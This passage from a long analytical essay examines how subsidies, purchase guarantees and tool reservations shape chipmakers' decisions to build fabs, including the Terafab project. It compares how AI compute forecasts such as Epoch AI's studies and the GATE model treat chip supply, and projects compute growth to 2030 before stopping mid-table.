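A government can also take on part of the risk. In the example, a grant that expires can prompt immediate construction at little more than half the size of one that stays open, because a chipmaker that can collect the money later has less reason to build now. A US law passed in July 2025 raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of qualifying investment and kept a requirement that construction start before the end of 2026. On a $20 billion fab, a 35% credit could be worth up to $7 billion, more than enough to justify building at once. The credit applies only to fabs in the United States, so it partly changes where companies build.

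Small grants are unlikely to affect timing. Texas has offered SpaceX $30 million toward a chip factory, about 0.2% of the first phase's cost of more than $16.8 billion (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*).

### Terafab

That factory is Terafab, which Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are developing. It is the most ambitious attempt by chip buyers to stop depending on a foundry. SpaceX plans to build it in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it will supply only Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI.

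A buyer that owns a fab has a stronger reason to build early than a foundry does, because its own business suffers if it goes without chips. But it gives up a foundry's main protection, the ability to sell to other customers. In the example, the gain from waiting is about 50% larger if the fab would be worth nothing in a slump. Musk's companies would have to value early chips highly to justify a fab with no outside customers.

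They also need a partner that knows how to make advanced chips. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and expects to contribute design, manufacturing and packaging expertise. In October Musk confirmed that he was also talking to TSMC. HardverFokusz.hu's *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026) ("TSMC and Elon Musk plan a joint chip factory") describes a possible joint venture in which Terafab would offer TSMC financing, an equity stake and fixed purchase agreements.

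This package would remove most of TSMC's reasons to wait, depending on the amounts. But the two sides disagreed publicly about who would control the fab. On 7 October, Musk said his companies would build and operate Terafab, and that TSMC might sublease part of it but would have no larger role. A week later, Wei said any arrangement was still open, except that "the fab has to be run by TSMC". *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) calls this TSMC's one firm condition.

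A sublease might satisfy both SpaceX and TSMC. SpaceX would pay for the land and the building, and TSMC would rent part of the building and run its own process there. That would spare TSMC the cost of construction, but the tools are the larger expense, so the purchase agreements would matter more.

Forecasters should give Terafab little weight for now. According to Zhang, SpaceX disclosed in a filing that it and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending. But HardverFokusz.hu reports that the project has started ordering tools from ASML and three other toolmakers, which is stronger evidence than an announcement. Those orders compete with those of established chipmakers. If Terafab receives EUV tools that TSMC or SK Hynix would have used sooner and better, it could reduce the supply of AI chips for a few years.

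### Reserving tools without buying them

A chipmaker can also limit its own risk by buying options on equipment. *Capacity Planning in the Semiconductor Industry* (Peng, Erhun and colleagues, 2012), by researchers from Stanford and Intel, develops a scheme with two ways to buy tools, one cheap with slow delivery and the other expensive with fast delivery. The chipmaker negotiates the price and delivery time of each, reserves quantities of both before it knows demand, and decides how many tools to order as forecasts improve. It uses slow delivery for the demand it is sure of and pays extra for the right to add more tools quickly.

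A reservation is worth most when tools are scarce. In the earlier example with a separate shell and $16 billion of tools, building the shell first was worth $6.9 billion, but only because the chipmaker could install the tools as soon as the shell was ready. Without a reservation, the tools would arrive a year late, and the chipmaker's best plan would be to wait, which was worth $5.2 billion. It should pay up to $1.7 billion for the reservation, about a tenth of the price of the tools.

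A toolmaker that accepted this fee could lose up to $3.7 billion on the tools in a slump and still break even, which means reselling them at a discount of no more than 23%. A discount that small is realistic if only one customer gives up its reservation. In an industry-wide slump, most customers would give up theirs, and the toolmaker would have no one to sell to.

### When the buyer fails too

Purchase guarantees have a similar flaw, because they pay out when demand for AI collapses, which is also when AI companies are most likely to run out of money. In the example, if a buyer has a 50% chance of failing in a slump, it has to promise twice as much, $14.4 billion, to make building now worthwhile.

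| Chance that the buyer fails in a slump | Payment it must promise ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.2 |
| 25% | 9.6 |
| 40% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 14.4 |
| 75% | 28.8 |

The owner can lose at most $12 billion on this fab in a slump. Once the chance of failure passes 40%, even a promise to cover the entire loss is not enough.

A buyer's average chance of failure is a poor guide to the value of its guarantee, which depends on how likely the buyer is to fail in a slump. A buyer with a 25% chance of failing regardless of demand needs to promise $9.6 billion. A buyer that never fails in a boom but fails in half of all slumps also has a 25% chance overall, but it needs to promise $14.4 billion.

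Deposits avoid this problem because the chipmaker already has the money. A bonus for early delivery in a boom also avoids it, because buyers can afford to pay then. But with a bonus the chipmaker bears the whole loss in a slump, which would not reassure a chief executive worried about a disaster.

OpenAI's finances in autumn 2026 show why a supplier would want cash from an AI lab rather than a guarantee. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI depends on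 investors to cover its losses, and it could not honor a large guarantee if they stopped.

Investors did become more nervous. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Reuters attributed the drop partly to worries about how AI companies would finance their spending and what returns it would bring. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

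The largest cloud companies are much safer guarantors, because they have profitable businesses outside AI. They still account for most of Nvidia's data center revenue, at $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in the latest quarter. But sales in Nvidia's other data center category, which includes specialist AI clouds and ordinary businesses, grew by 195% in a year. Judging by figures from secwatch.observer, its share of data center revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. Some buyers in that category are also large and profitable, so this is only a rough sign that Nvidia relies more on weaker customers than it did.

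Nvidia has given some of those customers financial support. Kress said that many AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles support. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned campus in Ohio, which will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in stages, starting in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

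For TSMC and the memory makers, a promise from Nvidia is much better than one from OpenAI. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, so the most it could owe on the Ohio leases is less than two quarters' profit. Yet a collapse in AI demand would reduce Nvidia's sales while its purchase commitments still came due, and it might also have to pay OpenAI's rent. In July it also held about $48 billion of shares in public companies, most of which it could not yet sell.

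Lenders had already come to see Nvidia as riskier before the OpenAI guarantee, though still very unlikely to default. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* that in July the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default reached a record 0.82% of the amount insured. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply at most about a 1.4% chance of default a year.

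Some suppliers may take on their customers' risk. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, reports industry discussion of memory makers giving financial support to AI customers. This could protect their orders for a time, but it would expose them to a collapse in AI demand as both sellers and investors.

### Orders after the fall in AI shares

Nvidia's results of 17 November give an early indication of whether orders have changed. Its $390 billion of supply commitments is a figure for 25 October, before share prices fell, so it cannot show how Nvidia reacted. After the fall, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company also raised its forecast for the following fiscal year.

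The January quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so Nvidia's forecast implies that revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, compared with 20% in the previous quarter. Nvidia tends to forecast cautiously, and its revenue for the October quarter beat the middle of its forecast by 7%. If it beat the forecast by as much again, weekly revenue would rise by about 12%. Either figure would mean slower growth, but a shortage of parts could explain that as easily as weaker demand. Neither is evidence that customers were cancelling orders by mid-November.

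### What money cannot speed up

Customers can use contracts to persuade a chipmaker to start a fab, but not to make it open much sooner once work has begun. If a guarantee moves the decision to build from December 2027 to December 2026, the first chips arrive a year earlier, but supply in 2027 does not increase.

Nvidia's experience supports this. After raising its commitments to $279 billion, it still expected supply to fall short of demand until at least early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. When customers offered to pay for production lines at SK Hynix in May, a source told Reuters that available capacity was "essentially zero".

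In the short run, much of the extra money goes to higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion in capital spending to the rising cost of chips and other components. That $25 billion increases suppliers' profits without adding to Microsoft's computing power.

If many chipmakers accept guarantees at the same time, they compete for the same tools. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools*, reports that fab construction worldwide had stretched delivery times for key equipment to as much as twice their earlier levels by July, and that Samsung and SK Hynix were considering ordering sooner because of it. Nam (2026), in *Securing equipment emerges as new variable for Korea's chip expansion plans*, reports that a shortage of lithography machines could constrain new fab complexes in South Korea, even with ASML expanding. A buyer that guarantees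 one fab may therefore get its chips earlier partly by delaying another fab, unless it also pays toolmakers to expand.

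## What compute forecasts assume about chip supply

Every forecast of AI compute relies on assumptions, stated or not, about how chipmakers will behave. Forecasters use four main methods, which differ in what they assume will happen when AI companies offer more money.

| Method | What chip supply does when AI companies spend more |
|---|---|
| Count capacity | Grows until factories, tools or workers run out |
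| Extend a past trend | Keeps growing at its old rate |
| Divide spending by price | Grows in proportion to spending |
| Add an adjustment cost | Grows, but each extra chip costs more |

### Counting capacity

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing 4× a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 400 times as many as Grok 4's training run, and would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If a single lab could get at most a fifth of the global supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million.

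Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30–100% a year. It based that range on TSMC's recent packaging expansions, which had fallen within it, and on similar growth in high-bandwidth memory. TSMC forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips a year after allowing for price increases.

Epoch AI projected much slower growth for wafers. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capex grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity 8%. If capex growth rose to 50% to match the AI market, the same ratio would give capacity growth of 27%. Epoch AI settled on 5–20% a year for leading-edge wafers, with about a fifth of them going to data center GPUs. TSMC's investment enters the forecast only here, as a fixed ratio of capacity growth to capex growth, so the forecast doesn't account for reasons TSMC might hesitate to invest.

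The median estimate was enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, more than four times what the trend required. Estimates ranged from 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did.

The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, similarly assumes that chip production grows about 1.65× a year and performance per chip about 1.35×. Together they raise the world's stock of AI compute tenfold, to 100 million H100-equivalents, between March 2025 and the end of 2027.

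Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled workers makes it unlikely that manufacturing capacity alone could provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. This limit is very loose. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations in a year at full speed, so reaching 10³⁶ would take growth of more than 4× a year until 2034. Patel's 2026 count of EUV tools gave a much tighter limit of about 200 gigawatts of chips a year by 2030.

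The accuracy of a capacity count depends on the company plans it uses. TSMC and ASML both raised their plans in July 2026, a few months after Patel made his estimate.

### Extending past trends

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* fits growth rates to 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Their performance grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year. If those trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips and cost $200 billion.

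The paper supports that figure by citing past growth in chip production and large commitments, such as the $500 billion Stargate project, but it does not model production. Two million chips will probably be available for one machine. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024 alone, so a rich enough buyer could assemble two million chips by outbidding others. But a forecast for one machine is weak evidence of total supply. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with nine months for the supercomputers in the paper. Companies can achieve that growth partly by putting more of their chips in one place.

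The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that a fab takes three to five years to build, but concludes that problems with chip production "can likely be overcome" for two reasons. Leading companies can take a larger share of existing chips, and production trends would allow a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030, more than the 10,000 times that current growth requires.

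Both reasons rest on Epoch AI's 2024 study, so the report is not independent evidence. The 100,000-fold figure is about twice the study's median for chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also projects that the main trends will continue, but lists supply bottlenecks, including chips, among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Dividing spending by price

A forecaster can also start with what AI companies plan to spend. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that hyperscalers were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year and that AI chips had historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives compute growth of about 2.2× a year. Epoch AI allowed for 2× to 3×, since compute had roughly tripled in 2025 with similar growth in spending.

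This method treats chip supply as perfectly elastic. It assumes that prices will keep falling on trend and that sellers will deliver as many chips as buyers can pay for at those prices. In a shortage, prices may not fall. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. If a shortage cancelled a full year's improvement in compute per dollar, 70% more spending would buy only 70% more compute.

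In this kind of forecast, growth slows when funding runs short. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs control most of the world's compute, growth of 4× a year would require AI capex to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It does not think this is possible unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Some projections do not model supply constraints. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate the environmental footprint of AI video in *Measured from the feed*. In their fastest case, the number of GPUs generating videos rises from about 73,000 in 2026 to 14.9 million in 2030. They present this case as an illustration and say the model omits supply constraints.

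### Adding lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* comes closer to the theory of investment under uncertainty. It assumes that investors do not know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase first and see what it earns before deciding on the next increase.

Each round also takes longer than the last.

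| What the lab needs | Size of its compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

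Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen as Epoch AI guessed.

So far there is no sign of that slowdown. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4×. But these estimates hardly test the forecast's assumption about fabs, because both labs could expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips without waiting for a new fab. The forecast also leaves out how a foundry decides whether to build. Its fab lead time starts when investors can credibly signal that they will fund a fab, but TSMC might still decline to build it.

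### How GATE prices speed

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment in compute leads to automation, which raises output and pays for more compute. It has an explicit cost for expanding quickly:

I_Q = [Q / (χaH)] × [(1 + a·I_q·H/Q)ᵡ − 1]

In this equation:

- Q is the existing stock of compute, in operations per year.
- H is hardware efficiency, the operations per year that one dollar buys at ordinary prices.
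- I_q is the value of the new compute at those ordinary prices.
- I_Q is what the economy actually has to spend to get it.
- a is the adjustment timescale, which is 2 years by default.
- χ is the exponent, which is 4 by default.

The formula is easier to read in terms of *g*, the new compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. A dollar's worth of new compute then costs [(1 + ag)ᵡ − 1] / (χag) dollars. The table applies the default values to a stock worth $100 billion.

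| Compute added in a year | Value at ordinary prices | Actual cost | Cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the stock | $10 billion | $13 billion | $1.34 |
| 25% | $25 billion | $51 billion | $2.03 |
| 50% | $50 billion | $188 billion | $3.75 |
| 100% | $100 billion | $1.0 trillion | $10 |
| 200% | $200 billion | $7.8 trillion | $39 |

Doubling the growth rate from 50% to 100% multiplies the bill by 5.3, and doubling it again to 200% multiplies it by a further 7.8. The last unit of compute costs even more than the average. Its price is (1 + ag)³ times the ordinary price, or 8 times at 50% growth and 27 times at 100%. If buyers had to pay that price for every chip, then at 100% growth a 1% higher price would increase the supply of new compute by about 0.5%, which makes GATE's supply inelastic by the usual definition.

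Epoch AI chose the exponent for chips by judgment. GATE uses quadratic costs, an exponent of 2, for ordinary capital such as machinery and buildings. Epoch AI assumed that chips are harder to scale because their supply chain is intricate, and chose 4 from a range of 3 to 5. Across that range, doubling the stock in a year costs 4.3 to 24 times the ordinary price.

The two-year timescale has more data behind it. A 2021 study by VerWey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 found that fabs took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI concluded from this that fab capacity can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs. But production starts well before a fab reaches full capacity, and Wei allows another one to two years to get there. The stock of compute can also grow without any new fab, if AI companies take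 wafers from other users or chip designs improve. Fab construction time is therefore a weak guide to how quickly compute can grow, and forecasts based on it could be too high or too low.

A rough test suggests GATE's default costs were far too high for 2025. The stock tripled that year, as buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for an H100, those would cost $325 billion. Tripling in a year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, at which GATE's formula multiplies the cost by about 12, to nearly $4 trillion. Yet AI capex was only approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Newer chips offer more compute per dollar than the H100, but that closes only part of the gap. With the mildest settings GATE allows, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, the multiple falls to 2.5.

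GATE's formula might fit better once AI companies have used up the wafers they can take from others.

### Why slow building and waiting are different

An adjustment cost can explain why a chipmaker expands slowly, and so can the value of waiting, which depends on uncertainty about demand. The adjustment cost in GATE depends on how fast the industry builds, so it applies even if everyone knows exactly what demand will be. When demand is uncertain, waiting has value even if building fast costs nothing extra.

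The $20 billion fab that will be worth either $40 billion or $8 billion in a year shows the difference. If its owner knew it would be worth the average, $24 billion, waiting would save only a year's interest. Under GATE's formula, a rush to build many such fabs would still be expensive. If demand is uncertain but toolmakers have every machine in stock at the normal price, the adjustment cost disappears. The owner still gains $7.3 billion by waiting, before subtracting the first year's profit lost by waiting.

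If AI turns out to be twice as valuable as people thought, a planner in GATE will pay more to build faster. But by the bad news principle, a larger boom gives a fab's owner no additional reason to build now unless it also makes a collapse less likely. A forecaster who represents chip supply only with an adjustment cost will therefore overestimate the effect of optimistic news about AI and underestimate the effect of guarantees against a slump.

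The two also work against each other, because a chipmaker that waits may have to rush later. In GATE, adding 50% to the stock in each of two years costs 4.7 times the value of the original stock, while waiting a year and then adding the same total at once costs 18.6 times that value. If rushing is really that expensive, chipmakers have a strong reason not to wait for certainty.

GATE's basic version leaves out uncertainty about what AI will earn, so its planner knows that the investment will pay off. That helps explain why the model recommends investing $25 trillion in AI immediately despite steep costs, a result that Epoch AI calls dubious in its essay on lead times. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, and Epoch AI expects this to moderate investment. Even then, the planner chooses on behalf of everyone, so the model has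 no foundry that would bear the loss if its fab sat empty but would lose much of the gain to its customers if the fab were full.

### Forecasts and measured growth

Most of these forecasts have been too low or about right so far. The table compares them with Epoch AI's measurements and the industry estimates of packaging capacity Epoch has collected.

| Forecast | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
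| Epoch AI 2024: H100 shipments in 2024 | 1.5–2 million | 2.7 million, including H200s |
| Epoch AI 2024: packaging at the end of 2025 | About 54,000 wafers a month | 65,000–75,000 |
| Epoch AI 2024: yearly growth in leading-edge wafers | 5–20% | About 50% in 2025 |
| Epoch AI 2024: yearly growth in compute flow | 1.8× to 2.8× | About 2.5× since 2024 |
| *AI 2027*: yearly growth in compute stock | 2.25× | About 3× in 2025 |
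| Epoch AI, May 2026: growth in compute stock in 2026 | 2× to 3× | About 2.6× in the latest year |

The expected packaging figure is the 34,000 wafers a month projected for the end of 2024, increased at TSMC's planned rate of 60% a year. The expected figure for compute flow is the expected growth in chip numbers multiplied by 1.38, the yearly growth factor for 16-bit performance per chip reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The measured growth in wafers is probably an overestimate.

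Growth in the stock seems to be slowing. The stock grew an average of 3.3× a year from 2022, but in November 2026 Epoch AI put growth in compute capacity over the previous year at 2.6×. One would expect this rate if the flow is growing 2.5× a year. If buyers added 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of 7 million in 2025 and add 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow 2.6× in 2026.

Flow may also be slowing. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

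Forecasters did worse at predicting which input would run short. Epoch AI's 2024 study and the supercomputer paper both predicted that power would be the main constraint. The 2024 study also described wafer production as unlikely to be the primary limit. It discussed whether Nvidia might outbid Apple and Qualcomm for advanced wafers, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, N3 wafers were scarce and AI was taking more than half of them, according to Chiam and colleagues. The forecast of total compute still held because suppliers expanded packaging faster than planned and TSMC got more wafers out of its fabs.

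### The case for elastic supply

That record is good evidence that chip supply responds to demand. According to Epoch AI, wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. Compute flow has still grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. An analyst who treated each shortage as a hard limit on compute would have been wrong several times in three years.

AI companies could also afford to pay suppliers such as memory makers and foundries much more, if that would persuade them to expand. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon cost about $53 billion in 2025. Paying twice as much would have added another $53 billion, which is small next to AI capex of nearly $1 trillion a year.

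Suppliers can sometimes respond within months. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's TPUs by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were also more powerful. One quarter can be misleading when a new product is ramping up, but no model based on fab construction time would have predicted this increase.

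A forecaster who looks only at fabs will also miss the half of supercomputer growth that came from better chips.

Earlier shortages eased largely because companies put existing capacity to new uses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 551,000 a year later. TSMC makes these chips on a version of N5. A fab begun after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could not have been producing them in early 2024, so nearly all of that tenfold increase came from lines TSMC already had or was already building. TSMC could easily find room for them. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of N5 capacity.

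HBM output grew in a similar way. Suppliers expected to double or triple it between 2023 and 2024, but much of the increase came from memory makers shifting capacity from ordinary DRAM. TSMC added a lot of new packaging equipment, but even there it benefited from a large plant it had probably begun building before the AI boom. The plant opened in 2023 and could eventually more than double TSMC's advanced packaging volume.

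This reply is strongest for wafers, because the large reserve that AI companies had to draw on is now much smaller. It is weaker for lithography, because ASML is making more new machines, and it does not apply to improvements in chip design.

The forecasts' good record therefore comes from a period when AI companies could grow mostly by using existing fabs differently. The N3 fabs that TSMC plans to open in 2027 and 2028 are among the first it chose to build because of AI demand, so their output will be a better test of how well wafer supply responds to higher spending.

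## How far committed capacity bounds compute growth to 2030

Knowing which fabs will open by 2030 gives a rough limit on wafers, but not on computing power. The growth of compute flow, the computing power of the AI chips produced in a year, is the product of three factors:

growth in flow = growth in advanced wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer

If TSMC makes 20% more advanced wafers, AI companies take a 10% larger share and each wafer yields 40% more computing power, the flow of new computing power to AI companies grows by a factor of about 1.85 (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.4). A shortage of packaging or memory can keep growth below that.

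### Values for 2027

TSMC is unlikely to repeat its 2025 jump in N3 and N5 output, because the fabs it was filling then are now full. It does not publish its planned capacity in wafers, so any figure for 2027 is a judgment. Growth of 20% that year seems reasonable, because two N3 fabs open but ramp up slowly, and N2 more than doubles from a small base.

If AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, as Chiam and colleagues forecast, AI's supply of N3 wafers grows by a factor of 1.43 with no increase in total N3 output. Taking all the remaining N3 output would then add at most another factor of 1.16. The 1.43 overstates the growth in AI's total wafer supply, because some of Nvidia's new N3 wafers replace N5 wafers it was using for Blackwell.

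Computing power per wafer is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7× in 2025, while worldwide output of advanced wafers grew about 1.5×. How much of the remaining growth came from computing power per wafer depends on how much AI's share of those wafers changed, and Epoch AI's publications differ on this. One gives a share of about 11% in both 2024 and 2025, which implies that computing power per wafer grew by about 1.75×. Another shows the share rising from 7.1% to about 10%, which implies only 1.25×.

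Nvidia's designs support the lower figure for that year. Epoch AI counts a GB200, a Blackwell GPU, as 2.53 H100-equivalents. The GB200 has two large dies and the H100 has one, so each Blackwell die does about 1.26 times as much computing as an H100 die. Both chips use versions of N5. Rubin should gain more because it also moves to N3. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance per chip every two years, or 1.7–2× a year, but part of that comes from using more silicon in each chip. This evidence fits a central estimate of 1.4× a year for growth in computing power per wafer, with a range of 1.25× to 1.6×.

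These figures count peak 8-bit operations, so they leave out improvements such as faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. The supply of AI services can therefore grow much faster than the supply of H100-equivalents.

### What packaging and memory allow

With 20% more wafers, a share factor of 1.43 and 1.4× the computing power per wafer, flow would grow 2.4× in 2027, but packaging may not allow that much. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI imply that CoWoS capacity averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025 and will average 85,000 in 2026. If capacity grows 43% during 2027, the same rate the estimates imply for 2026, it will average about 121,000, or 1.4 times the 2026 average. If computing power per packaging wafer also grows 1.4×, and Intel, Amkor and others add a tenth to TSMC's packaging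 capacity, flow can grow about 2.2×.

If AI companies can't package more processors, no wafers go to waste, because phone and PC makers will keep more of their N3 supply for another year. AI's share of N3 can grow by a factor of 1.3 in 2027, to 78%, within the packaging limit. It can then reach 86% in 2028.

Memory is a less certain limit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026, or nearly 80% of HBM demand. This implies that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM by bits. Each bit of HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area as other DRAM, so HBM takes up roughly 22–28% of DRAM wafers. For the same reason, converting all the freed capacity to HBM would increase its output by only 20–27%. In their base case, consumer shipments fall by 10–15%, which would allow 8–16% more HBM. Most HBM growth therefore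 has to come from new DRAM capacity, and little new cleanroom space opens before late 2027.

Rubin needs less memory per unit of computing power than the B300, the later version of Blackwell, because it carries about as much HBM but performs far more operations. Nvidia could therefore increase its output of computing power without a matching increase in memory. Rubin Ultra, the next version, needs more memory per unit of computing power than Rubin, with about four times as much memory per accelerator. Memory is more likely to limit growth once Nvidia makes Rubin Ultra in large numbers.

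| Factor | Estimate for 2027 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 1.2 | 1.1–1.35 |
| AI's share | 1.3 | 1.15–1.43 |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.4 | 1.25–1.6 |
| Compute flow | 2.2 | 1.6–2.5 |

The top of the last range is lower than the product of the three highest values, 3.1, because packaging would run out first.

### Which years a decision can still change

The table assumes that a company decides around mid-2027, which leaves only about three and a half years for the decision to affect supply before the end of 2030. It uses Wei's figures for how long a fab takes to build and ramp up.

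| Decision in 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbid phone and PC makers for wafers | Some effect | Large | Small | Small |
| Add packaging lines | Small | Large | Large | Large |
| Install tools sooner in finished buildings | None | Some | Large | Large |
| Start a new fab | None | None | Small | Some |
| Start developing a new process node | None | None | None | None |

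Outbidding other customers will add less AI compute after 2028 because AI chips will already take up most of the wafers. A fab that TSMC commits to in mid-2027 would start production between mid-2029 and mid-2030. If TSMC waits until mid-2028, the fab would contribute at most a few months of early production by the end of 2030.

### Three cases to 2030

In the first case, chipmakers build roughly what they have announced. Wafer growth peaks at 25% in 2028, when TSMC's 2026 budget takes full effect, and slows to 10% in 2030 because few fabs beyond those already chosen can open in time. In the second, chipmakers start building much faster in 2027. In the third, demand for AI chips slumps in 2028, and chipmakers cut investment and then recover.

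The table gives wafer growth, then growth in AI's share. Multiplying these two numbers together, and then by 1.4 for growth in computing power per wafer, gives growth in flow.

| Year | As announced | Faster building | Slump in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.20 × 1.30 | 1.20 × 1.30 | 1.20 × 1.30 |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 1.10 | 1.30 × 1.10 | 0.85 × 0.85 |
| 2029 | 1.20 × 1.05 | 1.35 × 1.05 | 1.40 × 1.20 |
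| 2030 | 1.10 × 1.00 | 1.40 × 1.00 | 1.15 × 1.10 |

If capacity is built as announced, the flow of new compute grows 2.2× in 2027, 1.9× in 2028, 1.8× in 2029 and 1.5× in 2030. If fabs are built faster, it grows almost 2× in 2030. In the slump scenario, AI companies buy 28% fewer wafers in 2028, but the chips on each wafer are better, so the flow stays level. It then grows 2.4× in 2029 as idle fabs come back into use.

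The next table converts flow to stock, the computing power of all AI chips sold so far. If flow grows 2.5× in 2026, buyers will add about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, bringing the stock to about 53 million. The last column shows what would happen if flow kept growing 2.5× a year.

| End of year | As announced | Faster building | Slump in 2028 | Past trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
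| 2027 | 123 million | 123 million | 123 million | 134 million |
| 2028 | 260 million | 266 million | 195 million | 337 million |
| 2029 | 501 million | 548 million | 364 million | 845 million |
| 2030 | 872 million | 1,100 million | 663 million | 2,114 million |

Faster building adds only 2% to the stock by the end of 2028, 9% by the end of 2029 and 26% by the end of 2030, although by then chipmakers are producing about 50% more wafers a year. The slump leaves the stock 24% lower than in the first case. In all three cases the stock grows about 1.9× to 2.1× a year on average, well below the 2.5× that the past trend implies.

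Chip design matters more than any of these differences. In the first case, the stock would reach 632 million in 2030 if computing power per wafer grew 1.25× a year instead of 1.4×, and 1.3 billion if it grew 1.6×. A forecaster who knew exactly how many fabs chipmakers would build would therefore still face a twofold range.

Until 2030, the number of fabs would probably limit output before the number of EUV tools did. If AI used about 0.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, it would use about 2.7 million advanced wafers in 2030 with capacity as announced. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the ratio for Rubin systems, that is enough for about 49 gigawatts of chips. Faster building would raise this to about 72 gigawatts. Both figures are below even the 100 gigawatts that Patel's lithography estimates allow if AI gets half of the world's EUV capacity.

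The 49 gigawatts would not satisfy every buyer's plans. In the interview with Patel, the host recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take all 49.

### How quickly the stock slows

When flow has grown 2.5× a year for a long time, the stock is about 1.67 times the latest year's flow. The table shows what happens if flow then grows only 1.5× a year, starting from a year in which buyers add 100 units of compute.

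| Year | Flow | Stock at end of year | Growth in stock |
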